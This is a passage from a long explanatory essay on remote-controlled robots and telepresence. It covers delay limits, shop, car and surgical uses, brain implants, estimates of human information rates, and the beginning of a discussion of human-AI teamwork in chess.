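Delay is only a nuisance for video, but it can make force feedback unstable. Suppose the robot's hand presses on a surface that behaves like a spring with stiffness k. The operator should feel a push equal to k times the depth of the dent. If the signals take a time T to go out and back, the operator instead feels the push that was right T seconds ago. It is too weak while they press in, and too strong while they pull back, so it throws their hand outwards. If the hand moves in and out by a distance A, at ω radians a second, the delayed spring adds this much energy to it in each cycle:

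W = πkA² sin(ωT)

Without delay, W is zero, because a real spring gives back only the energy it has stored. With a short delay, W is positive, so the shaking grows unless something absorbs the energy. Damping, which is resistance that increases with speed, absorbs πbωA² per cycle, where b is its strength. Since sin(ωT) is never more than ωT, damping always absorbs more than W if b is greater than kT.

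Engineers can create damping in software by making the operator's equipment resist movement, but the operator has to push against it all the time. The amount of damping needed depends on the delay, which has a minimum set by physics. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes at least 30 milliseconds to travel 3,000 km and back.

The figures in this table assume a fairly soft surface, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, which gives by one millimetre under the weight of a small apple.

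| Link | Distance | Shortest round trip | Damping needed (newton-seconds per metre) | Push needed to move a hand at half a metre a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a region | 100 km | 1 ms | 1 | 0.5 newtons (weight of 50 g) |
| Manila to Tokyo | 3,000 km | 30 ms | 30 | 15 newtons (1.5 kg) |
| London to Sydney | 17,000 km | 170 ms | 170 | 85 newtons (nearly 9 kg) |
| Earth to the Moon, by radio | 384,000 km | 2.6 s | 2,600 | 1,300 newtons (about 130 kg) |

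A harder surface would need proportionally more. Engineers can also weaken the forces the operator feels. In 1989 Robert Anderson and Mark Spong published a method that keeps the system stable at any constant delay, but it makes hard objects feel soft when the delay is long.

### How much delay people can tolerate

Even without force feedback, people perform worse when they see the results of their movements late. In 1993 Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people point at targets on a screen. With a lag of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64 per cent longer than with almost no lag, and the error rate roughly tripled. Xu and colleagues (2014) tested delays on a surgical simulator. They considered delays of up to 200 milliseconds ideal and 300 suitable, found 400 to 500 tiring, and thought surgery would be very difficult above 800.

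By these standards, an operator in Manila is close enough to work in Tokyo. London to Sydney is marginal, because light takes 170 of the ideal 200 milliseconds to make the round trip, and indirect cable routes and routers add further delays. A camera that takes 46 pictures a second can also take up to 22 milliseconds to capture a movement, nearly as long as the minimum round trip between Manila and Tokyo.

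The XPRIZE organisers first planned to put each robot at least 100 km from its operator. They dropped the requirement because that distance adds far less delay than Wi-Fi and high-definition video do, according to Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024) in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*. At the final, the teams measured an average network delay of one millisecond and a maximum of 100 milliseconds. The competition therefore provides little evidence about how well telepresence works across an ocean.

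### Letting the robot handle the contact

In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT studied people who controlled a mechanical hand with delays of a second or more. The operators stopped steering continuously and instead made one short movement at a time, waiting to see the result before making the next. For an operator on Earth, a job with ten such movements would take at least 26 seconds longer if the hand were on the Moon. That is tolerable for turning over rocks, and Minsky thought remote control of a lunar vehicle would be "slow but productive". Mars is much further away, and he complained that it took a week of planning to get the Viking 2 lander to turn over one stone.

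Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control to get around this problem. The operator sends the robot an instruction, such as "move down until you touch something, then grip with five newtons", instead of steering its hand onto the object. The robot measures the force and adjusts its own grip. The T in the stability rule is then the robot's reaction time, perhaps a millisecond, wherever the operator is. Distance still makes the operator wait once per instruction, but the waits become rarer as each instruction covers more of the task.

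But an instruction like "pick up the cup" is only useful if somebody has already programmed or trained the robot to pick up cups. Long-distance work therefore pushes engineers to give robots more skills of their own, even when the goal is to employ people.

### Strangers driving robots

Seventeen teams brought their robots to Long Beach, California, for the XPRIZE final in November 2022. The developers were not allowed to drive the robots, so each team had 45 minutes to train a judge, who then had 25 minutes to complete ten tasks in order. The tasks included driving the robot through a narrow gap, picking out full canisters by their weight, using a power drill, and finding a rough stone by touch alone.

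Four teams completed the whole course. NimbRo's best time was 5 minutes 50 seconds, and Pollen Robotics, a French start-up, took 10 minutes 50 seconds. The other two took more than 21 minutes. Sven Behnke and colleagues write that NimbRo's average of 35 seconds per task was not much slower than a person doing the tasks directly. Behnke heads the winning lab, so a timed run by a person on the same course would be better evidence.

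This is still good support for the claim that robots' bodies are ahead of their minds. Three of the four teams that finished used commercial robot arms, and a judge with less than an hour's training could use them to undo a bolt with a drill. However, even the 12 best teams completed the drill task in only 42 per cent of their runs and the stone task in 25 per cent. In many runs, time ran out. When teams did attempt the tasks, they succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the drill and 60 per cent with the stone.

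Touch had also been the weakest area in the semifinals. The top 20 teams earned only 54 per cent of the available points for giving operators the force and touch feedback they needed, compared with 87 per cent for making them feel present. At the final, most teams whose equipment pushed back on the operator's arms did better than teams without this force feedback. Hauser and colleagues report this as a correlation, and richer teams may have been able to afford better equipment overall. AVATRINA, an American university team, finished fourth without force feedback to the arms.

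The systems were unreliable for a technology meant to replace being there in person. In 32 per cent of runs, the robot took a long time to start moving. Network faults were the most common cause of failure. Only two of the 17 robots tried to walk. One fell on the qualifying day and never made a scored run, and the other fell after hitting a pillar.

Conversation went much better. In the semifinals, judges felt they could sense the other person's emotions in 92 per cent of entries. The organisers cut most of the questions about personal contact from the final because nearly every good team scored well on them.

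### Japanese shops and cafés

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, is named after Susumu Tachi's 1980 idea. In August 2020 it began a trial at a FamilyMart convenience store, where a pilot wearing a headset in the company's office remotely moved every bottle from the back room to the shelf. Telexistence (2020) planned to add rice balls, sandwiches and boxed lunches, and hoped shop staff would work remotely in several stores. A year earlier, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government had imagined convenience stores that stayed open around the clock with operators in different time zones.

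The company soon handed most of the work to software. In 2022 Telexistence announced that it would put TX SCARA, a robot arm built only to restock bottles and cans, into 300 FamilyMart stores. The robot normally works by itself. According to Oitzman, an editor at The Robot Report, if it drops or misplaces a drink, a remote operator puts on a headset and fixes the problem so the shop's staff can keep working. NVIDIA, which supplies the processors, says the robot restocks drinks without help more than 98 per cent of the time. At that rate, a shop that sells 1,000 drinks a day could still have up to 20 failures a day.

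The operators can work from outside Japan. In October 2025 the news site Rest of World reported that about 60 people in an office in Manila were monitoring robots in more than 300 Tokyo stores (quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*). The operators took over about 4 per cent of the time, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*. This is the clearest case so far of what Baldwin predicted, because people in an office are selling manual skill across a border, although the work is mostly recovering fallen cans.

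The next robot may need even less help from remote operators. On 19 November 2026 FamilyMart said it would begin a national rollout of TX Ghost in January 2027. The robot can shelve about 1,800 drinks a day, and in trial stores the new system cut the work of managing and restocking drinks by about 70 per cent, according to Mynavi News' *ファミマが飲料補充ロボットを2027年1月から本格導入* (2026). Fallen bottles were one of the main reasons for calling operators in Manila, and The Straits Times' *Japan’s FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered drink restocking robots* reports that TX Ghost can reposition them by itself.

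Minsky blamed the slow progress of telepresence on engineers who were too good at solving immediate problems. If a mechanical hand couldn't join two pipes, they redesigned the pipe fittings instead of building a better hand. FamilyMart's new system similarly makes the robot's job easier, with a digital stock shelf that tracks what staff have put where. Six years after the first trial, the robots still handle only drinks.

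In Japan's other well-known example, five OriHime-D robots served customers in a temporary Tokyo café in 2018. Ten people with conditions such as ALS controlled them from home and earned 1,000 yen an hour, according to the World Economic Forum's *In this Tokyo cafe, the waiters are robots operated remotely by people* (2018). The café became permanent in 2021, and one of its pilots, a trained barista, makes coffee through a robot, according to Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections*.

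The operator, Ory Laboratory, is now opening a permanent bar in Kyoto where customers taste sake while pilots tell them about the breweries through robots, according to Head Topics' *京都に分身ロボットスナック常設店、日本酒飲み比べプレミアム席も展開*. Customers come partly to talk to the pilot, so a more capable robot would not make the pilot unnecessary. The work also requires little dexterity from the robots, and the XPRIZE semifinals suggest that telepresence is best at conversation. Customer demand for these conversations limits how many pilots the bar can employ.

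### Homes

Homes are harder for robots than stockrooms because every home is different. 1X, a California robotics company, began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid robot for housework, at $20,000 or $499 a month. It planned the first American deliveries for 2026. NEO is supposed to do simple jobs by itself. For a job it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a headset controls the robot.

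Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before it went on sale. An operator controlled everything it did during her visit. It took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. At that rate, loading 30 items would take 50 minutes. That is much too slow for Baldwin's hotel, but the robot was an early model, and many owners might not mind the slow pace while they were out.

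The larger problem is that a stranger can see inside the house. 1X says owners must approve each session, can mark rooms as off limits, and can have the robot blur people in the video. These controls would help, but an operator can't tidy a bedroom without seeing what is in it, including letters and medicines. Private images have leaked from a much simpler machine, the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that contractors in Venezuela had posted pictures from test versions in online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the recording, but probably hadn't expected the pictures to be posted online.

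### Cars

Vay, a German company, has people drive ordinary cars from a distance. Since early 2024, its remote drivers in Las Vegas have delivered hire cars to customers, who then drive themselves. With a total delay of 200 milliseconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h is almost three metres ahead of where the remote driver sees it. Vay keeps its drivers in the same region as the cars and limits the cars' speed.

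Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, uses supervisory control. When a car can't determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends pictures and a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path. The car still steers and brakes itself, and can reject the suggestion if it conflicts with its sensor data. A one-second delay makes the passenger wait but can't directly cause a crash, so the worker can be far away. In February 2026, Waymo told a US Senate committee that some of these workers were in the Philippines.

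Sharing remote workers between cars saves a company money because the cars normally need help at different times, but the system has trouble in an emergency, when they all need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person, and so many requests came in at once that answers were late. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

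### Surgery

On 7 September 2001 Jacques Marescaux, operating remotely from New York, removed the gall bladder of a woman in Strasbourg. The operation took 54 minutes, with an average delay of 155 milliseconds over a dedicated fibre line. Light in a straight fibre would account for about 62 milliseconds of that, and most of the rest came from the video equipment and the cable's longer route. The operation showed that remote surgery was possible. A regular service began in February 2003, when Mehran Anvari, a surgeon in Hamilton, Ontario, started operating remotely on patients in North Bay, about 400 km away. By 2005 he and his colleagues had reported more than 20 of these operations in *Annals of Surgery*.

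Chinese hospitals have done much of the recent work on remote surgery. A randomised trial published in *The BMJ* in January 2026 compared remote with local robotic surgery in 72 patients who needed kidney or prostate operations. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and their operations succeeded about as often as the local ones. The trial was small, so it could have missed rare but serious failures. Surgeons have also operated over greater distances. In June 2024 Zhang Xu, in Rome, operated on a patient in Beijing with a reported delay of 135 milliseconds, and a year later Vipul Patel, in Florida, removed the prostate of a man in Angola.

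Surgery suits telepresence better than housework does. The surgeon already sits at a console a few metres from the patient and looks at a screen, so moving the console to another country changes very little. A specialist's time is also valuable enough to pay for the equipment. Remote surgery can bring in a better surgeon, but it doesn't yet remove the need for local ones, because another surgical team stays beside the patient to take over if the connection fails.

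### What still fails

Touch is furthest from being solved. A human fingertip senses pressure, stretch, vibration and temperature across its whole surface, which lets us notice an object slipping before we see it move. None of the XPRIZE finalists covered a robot in touch-sensitive skin, because such skins are complicated and break easily. Many operators do without touch and watch carefully instead, which is one reason they work slowly.

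Less is known about fatigue. An XPRIZE run lasted at most 25 minutes, while a work shift lasts eight hours. Operators who control a robot's arms by holding up their own will tire sooner than those using a joystick. For operators who mostly watch robots work, the problem is staying alert.

Motion sickness comes from a mismatch between what the eyes see and what the inner ear senses. Redrawing the picture inside the headset fixes this when the operator's head turns. It doesn't help when the robot drives while the operator sits still, because the operator then sees movement that the inner ear doesn't sense. Three XPRIZE teams used ordinary screens instead, and one, Team Northeastern, finished third. The operators lost some sense of depth, so Team Northeastern's robot projected laser lines onto the floor to show the robot's width.

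A lost connection matters more for some machines than for others. A shelf-stocking arm can just stop. A two-legged robot may fall over unless it can balance by itself, and a car needs to find somewhere safe to pull in. NimbRo sent its control signals twice in case some were lost, and restarted any program that crashed. Deliberate interference is harder to guard against. In 2015 researchers at the University of Washington showed that an attacker on the network could alter the commands to an experimental surgical robot, or take it over completely. Encryption would stop many such attacks, but an attacker can still cut the connection.

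### Controlling a robot through an implant

The brain interfaces that Musk and others want can also be used for telepresence, with an implant replacing the gloves and joysticks. In 2012 researchers from BrainGate reported that a woman who had been paralysed for nearly 15 years had used an implant to control a robotic arm, lift a bottle and drink her coffee. The arm was beside her, but the same signals could control a distant one. In 2008 Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues had already used brain signals from a monkey walking on a treadmill in North Carolina to make a robot walk in Kyoto.

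In an experiment by Flesher and colleagues, a man with electrodes in his brain controlled a robotic hand and felt what it touched. NimbRo's judges had the same kind of two-way connection through motors on their hands. Gloves carry more information than implants, because a glove can track 20 finger joints continuously, while the best implants have to infer a few movements from noisy signals.

Supervisory control reduces how much information the implant has to carry. In 2025 Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this with electrodes on the scalp. A paralysed man had to move four blocks with a robotic arm. He chose the goals, while an AI system watched the blocks through a camera, guessed which one he was aiming for, and provided most of the skill needed to move it. He finished in about six and a half minutes with the system's help and couldn't complete the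 task without it.

For people with working hands, gloves are faster and more precise than an implant and need no surgery, so an implant would add very little to the work of the operators in Manila. It could matter a great deal to the café's pilots, because ALS eventually takes away the small movements that some of them use to control their robots. An implant might let those pilots keep working after that.

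## Is communication speed what limits people?

Musk's argument for implants assumes that people have far more to tell a computer than they can speak or type. If the brain forms intentions only about as fast as people already speak and type, a faster channel would add little. Researchers can measure how much information a person conveys each second, but the result depends on what they count as information.

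### Bits in a click and bits in a word

When a person chooses one target from several, such as a letter on a screen, researchers often use the Wolpaw formula, which *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) gives as:

R = (1/T) × [log2 N + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2((1 − P)/(N − 1))]

R is the information rate in bits per second, T is the average time per selection in seconds, N is the number of targets, and P is the proportion of selections that are correct. The first term in the brackets is the information in an error-free selection, and the other two terms reduce that amount to account for mistakes. For someone choosing among 32 keys twice a second, getting one selection in ten wrong lowers the rate from 10 bits per second to 8.1.

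The formula assumes that every target is equally likely, which is true in a test where a computer lights up squares at random but not in writing. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* applies the formula to a speller that flashes 36 characters at someone wearing scalp electrodes. Each correct choice counts as 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 seconds, so the best possible rate is about 3.4 bits per second. But English letters are easy to predict, so each one conveys only about one bit on average. Someone writing English with the same speller would convey about 0.7 bits per second.

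Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second also measures how well a person clicks on targets. On a 30-by-30 grid, each correct click would be worth about 9.8 bits, so the record would require little more than one click a second. The record is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the same person could tell a computer what to do.

For language, the calculation is simpler:

R = W × C × H / 60

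The information rate of speech, in bits per minute, is the number of words a minute times the number of characters in a word times the entropy of English. Entropy here means the average information in a character for someone who has read the preceding text. Neuralink's speech participant reached 75 words a minute. At six characters a word, including the space, and one bit a character, that is 7.5 bits per second. Ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute, is 15 bits per second.

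In 1951 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated how much information each letter of English carries on average by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. His estimate was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when they could see the previous 100 letters. Other assumptions give very different information rates for the same words.

| Assumption about English | Bits per character | Implant, 75 words a minute | Speech, 150 words a minute |
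|---|---|---|---|
| All letters and the space equally likely | 4.75 | 36 | 71 |
| Common letters more likely, but no context | 4.0 | 30 | 60 |
| Shannon's upper estimate | 1.3 | 9.8 | 20 |
| Usual round figure | 1.0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Shannon's lower estimate | 0.6 | 4.5 | 9 |

The choice of H changes the result eightfold, much more than the twofold difference between the implant and ordinary speech. Different choices of H also explain why published figures for speech disagree. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites one estimate of 39 bits per second, based on speech sounds, and another of 13, based on words. Sounds look more informative if the calculation ignores most of the context that helps a listener predict them. The lower estimates are fairer for comparing a person with an AI system, because a system that can already predict the next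 word gains little information from hearing it.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister are neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, and the journal *Neuron* later published their paper. They define the rate as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

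where A is the set of things a person might do in the next second, and C is the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about the next action, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context. For a typist who copies a manuscript perfectly, the second term is zero because the manuscript determines every key. The task also determines which differences count. Striking a key a millisecond later doesn't change the text, so it adds no information.

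They applied this reasoning to laboratory experiments, games and memory contests.

| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
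| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Information in the choice, divided by reaction time | about 5 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second at 1 bit each | 28 to 45 |

The cube record is Zheng and Meister's best answer to the objection that slow fingers hold typists back, because it separates taking in information from acting on it. Tommy Cherry studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded in just over seven. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in nearly 12 bits per second while his hands had little to do. Memorising the cube could have slowed him down, but the card memoriser took in information faster still and had to remember the order for five minutes. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

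The figure of 10 bits per second is very approximate. Reading is up to four and a half times as fast, and Zheng and Meister say many of their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two either way. Their preprint also seems to understate the rate for the best Tetris players, which it gives as 7 bits per second. These players place three or four pieces a second, each in one of up to 36 positions. A choice among 36 carries 5.2 bits, so on those assumptions the rate should be 16 to 21. None of this supports Musk's claim, which requires people to have hundreds or thousands of bits per second to communicate.

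Communication speed doesn't seem to limit ordinary office work either. A typist at 120 words a minute could produce 57,600 words in an eight-hour day, most of a novel. People who write for a living rarely manage a tenth of that, so typing speed can't be limiting them for most of the day.

The senses are much faster. Zheng and Meister calculate that each of the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. They round this to a billion and divide it by ten bits per second for behaviour, which gives a ratio of 100 million that they call the sifting number. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares everything the eye could transmit with only the part of behaviour that matters for a task. But the merge argument is about output, and the low figure for output doesn't depend on the ratio.

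Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having much more to express the "Musk illusion". A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistakenly feels able to do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

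His "may" is important, because nobody has explained why the limit exists. Zheng and Meister point out that a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions, and that the prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. They suspect that thinking evolved from steering towards food, which an animal can do in only one direction at a time. If that is right, the bottleneck is in how the brain organises thought, and a faster connection to the outside world would not remove it. But because the limit is unexplained, it could also turn out to be something engineers can change.

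### What the critics accept

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and catch themselves when they trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he told the *New York Times*, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight" (Zimmer, 2024). His objection matters for someone steering a humanoid robot, who might want the robot to copy every small correction of balance. It doesn't help Musk's case much, because people can't use these signals to tell an AI what they want.

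In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in fast implants, accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second for behaviour but argues that the body can express more. Fourteen groups of joints, each with ten possible positions and sampled ten times a second, give 14 × log2 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But this calculation assumes that every posture is equally likely at every moment, and people don't choose a new posture at random every tenth of a second.

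Angle's better argument is that reading a slow decision can require a very detailed recording. A speed camera needs a sharp photograph to capture the few characters on a number plate. Similarly, Harrell's electrodes produce millions of voltage measurements a second, but his 56 words a minute carry only about 5.6 bits per second. More electrodes could therefore make an implant more accurate without letting the user say more. Angle also argues that people want to feel themselves moving or seeing, and that telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. That is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost those abilities, but it has little to do with keeping up with AI.

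The most careful reply allows that thought may be faster than current measurements show. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, notes that the existing measurements all come from people using natural bodies on fixed tasks, so the size of any faster internal stream "remains an empirical question". Jiang distinguishes between what an implant records, what a decoder can extract, and what the user would confirm as their own. For example, a word can be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and a person can prepare a movement and then cancel it. Jiang expects better decoding to bring large early gains, then diminishing returns as the user's own choices become the slow part.

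The reading speeds Zheng and Meister give suggest roughly where those returns would run out. If an implant wrote perfect sentences instantly and the user read each one before sending it, at 28 to 45 characters a second, the user could approve 280 to 450 words a minute. That is two or three times the speed of speech, and the user could go faster only by sending sentences unread.

### Bostrom's objection

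Nick Bostrom had rejected brain interfaces as a likely route to superintelligence ten years earlier, in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his argument that the surgery is risky, our existing channels are hard to beat, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He says the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, which a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting. An implant that delivered more would not help unless the rest of the brain could also think faster. Replacing that much of the brain would amount to building a general AI, which would not need to be inside a person's head.

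Bostrom also argues that healthy people can get most of an implant's benefits from a computer outside the body. This objection is stronger now than when he wrote it, because people can talk to AI systems in ordinary language. His evidence on surgical risk is weaker. He cites worse verbal fluency and memory in Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants, which differ from Neuralink's threads in position and purpose.

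Bostrom's point about the eye doesn't directly answer Musk, who worries about output. His last step also overlooks the possibility that a device might help by taking over one slow mental operation, such as holding a long list in mind, well before anyone could replace the whole brain. Supporters of such a device would need to say which operation it would take over and, in the case of a list, why the list couldn't go on a screen.

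### Catching intent before it becomes words

People often know roughly what they want before they can say it. If finding the words is the slow part, a device that reads the intention could help, even though speech is fast enough once the words are ready. The search for words might also explain why writers spend so little of the day typing.

Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to join the headset start-up Conduit. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she imagines a morning in 2027 when the labels on an AI agent's graph confuse her. Every ten seconds, the headset's model turns her vague reactions into a request, and the agent starts fixing the graph while she reads on. The recordings would be noisy, but she expects context to correct them, much as a map helps a phone work out which street it is on.

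These are predictions. The only result Bashkansky reports is that the similarity between predicted and actual text rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each equal gain takes several times as much data as the one before. The first request in her imagined morning has 22 words and takes ten seconds, which is 132 words a minute, only about the speed of ordinary speech. The real benefit would be that she could keep reading while sending it.

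*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes decoding sentences that people with brain implants only imagined saying. Because inner speech is already in words, decoding it saves people the effort of speaking but not of finding the words. To avoid broadcasting private thoughts, the team also tested a decoder that stayed off until the user imagined a password.

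A device that reads half-formed intentions would depend heavily on the AI's guesses. The better an AI predicts what someone wants, the fewer bits that person has to send, and the less useful a fast connection is. An AI that sees the same graph as the user and tracks their eyes with a cheap camera might guess, without any signal from the brain, that the labels are confusing.

### Shorter delays

Rate and delay are different things. A lorry full of hard drives moves an enormous amount of data per second but takes hours to deliver the first bit. The time to send a message is

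t = D + B/R

where D is the delay before the first bit arrives, B is the number of bits and R is the rate. For a one-bit message such as "stop", raising the rate from 10 to 1,000 bits per second saves at most a tenth of a second. Reducing the delay could matter as much.

Some evidence suggests that reading the nervous system directly can do this. In 2011 Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin recorded electrical signals from the scalps and leg muscles of people in a driving simulator. They could detect an emergency stop about 130 milliseconds before the driver pressed the brake pedal. At 100 km/h, a car travels 3.6 metres in that time. Braking that much earlier could save lives, but the benefit is limited to tasks where a person reacts to something sudden. Software that watches the road can also react sooner than the driver.

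In most work with AI, the main delay in sending information is the pause to phrase a question. Suppose someone consults an AI 100 times an hour and takes five seconds to ask each question. An implant that cut this to one second would save under seven minutes an hour. At Zheng and Meister's reading speeds, a 200-word answer takes about 27 to 43 seconds to read, so 100 of them would take about 44 to 71 minutes even if asking took no time. Although the eye takes in a great deal at once, people still have to read an argument line by line. Musk may therefore be wrong to worry about how fast people can send information rather than how fast they can take it in.

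### A link that people learn to use

Bashkansky hopes that by 2035 her AI will feel like "a sixth sense and another limb". On this view, nobody has to translate between brain and computer in advance, because the brain learns what the signals mean, much as a baby learns to use its eyes and hands.

Experiments in monkeys show that brains can learn an artificial sense. In 2015 Maria Dadarlat, Joseph O'Doherty and Philip Sabes stimulated each monkey's cortex through eight electrodes, in patterns that encoded the direction and distance from its hand to an invisible target. The patterns had no natural meaning, but with practice the monkeys used them to find the target and combined them sensibly with what they could see.

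Learning to send new signals may be harder. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) had monkeys move a cursor with their brain activity, then changed how the decoder converted that activity into movement. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new decoder used patterns their neurons already produced, but struggled if it required unfamiliar ones. Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys could develop new patterns over several days of training. A dense link might therefore become more useful with practice, though moving a cursor is very different from thinking jointly with an AI.

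Sauerbrei's objection is the best support for this idea. Balance uses far more information than conscious thought because people don't have to attend to it. If the brain could learn to process an AI's signals the same way, the limit on conscious tasks might not apply. But people usually can't explain how they keep their balance. Someone who received an AI's conclusions as hunches might act faster with even less idea whether the conclusions were right.

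### A test that would settle the question

Showing that an able-bodied person gets more done with an implant than with their hands and voice would settle the question. Researchers have made similar comparisons with simpler devices. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* had people use both a mouse and a headband that reads electrical signals from the forehead. The mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second and the headband 0.3 to 0.5. The formula for these scores differs from Neuralink's and divides the difficulty of a movement by the time it takes. For example, a target 15 times as far away as it is wide has a difficulty of log2(15 + 1), or 4 bits, so reaching it in 0.8 seconds gives 5 bits per second. The different formula may be why the mouse looks slower here than in Neuralink's comparison, which gives able-bodied users 8 to 10 bits per second.

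A fair test of the merge argument would measure finished work instead of clicks. Each participant might direct an AI agent through a set of unfamiliar tasks, sometimes with the implant and sometimes with a keyboard, mouse and dictation, after equal practice with both. The same AI would have to help in both conditions, or gains from a better language model could be mistaken for gains from the implant. A third condition, with an eye tracker and no brain signal, would show how much the AI could guess without the implant. If participants finished several times as much correct work with the implant, that would be strong evidence against Zheng and Meister's prediction.

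No surgeon is likely to operate on healthy people just to test this. But Neuralink could ask participants who can still speak, such as its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, to do the same tasks by voice alone and then with voice and implant together. The comparison would show how much the implant adds for someone who can already talk to an AI, though not whether an implant works better than a pair of hands.

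## Does a person still add anything to a capable AI?

Even if a healthy person got far more work done with an implant than with a keyboard, an AI working alone might do better still. Implants, drugs, gene editing and telepresence all rest on the assumption that a more capable or better-connected person improves the joint result. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, distinguish two kinds of improvement that a human-AI team can bring:

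augmentation = P(team) − P(person alone)

synergy = P(team) − the higher of P(person alone) and P(AI alone)

P is performance on whatever measure matters. If a person scores 60, an AI 90 and the two together 80, the augmentation is 20 points (80 − 60) and the synergy is minus 10 (80 − 90). The person is right to use the AI, but an employer who cares only about the score would use the AI alone.

### Why a person might help

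People and machines may make different mistakes, so a person can add something even when the AI is more capable. Suppose an AI finds 80 per cent of the faults in a design and a person finds only 50 per cent. If the faults they miss are unrelated, together they miss just 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5), half as many as the AI would miss alone. The person adds nothing if they find only faults that the AI also finds.

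Scientific peer review provides some evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for an AI and a person, so adding a person to a panel of AI reviewers should bring in more new criticisms than adding another AI. But two people agreed even less often, 3.4 per cent of the time. The similarity among AI reviewers therefore seems to explain more of the gap than any difference between human and machine minds, and developers might get some of the same variety by training models differently from one another.

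AAAI, a large AI conference, tested AI-written reviews for its 2026 meeting and surveyed authors and reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 49.4 per cent agreed that the AI had missed points a person would probably have caught, while 14.0 per cent disagreed. These are opinions, and some came from reviewers, whose own work the AI was imitating.

People also contribute context and goals. An architect may remember that a client hated the dark kitchen in her last house, even if no file mentions it. An AI can recover much of this context by asking questions or reading old emails, so the human advantage shrinks as people let it see more of their work. Goals are harder for an AI to take over, because the client partly decides what she wants.

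Supporters of amplification also point out that external tools have always made people better at thinking. Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick to see how much it slowed his writing, and wondered how civilisation would have developed if every writing tool had been that clumsy. This history is good evidence of augmentation but little evidence of synergy, because the earlier tools could not do the work by themselves.

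### Chess teams from 2005 to the present

Chess players have tested human-computer teams for longer than anyone else. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each using a computer, according to a history by Ozymandias (2019), a pseudonymous player in later events. In 2005 a "freestyle" tournament allowed players any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers and four chess programs. Their opponents included grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher, who also had computers. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about three points in 1,000 games.

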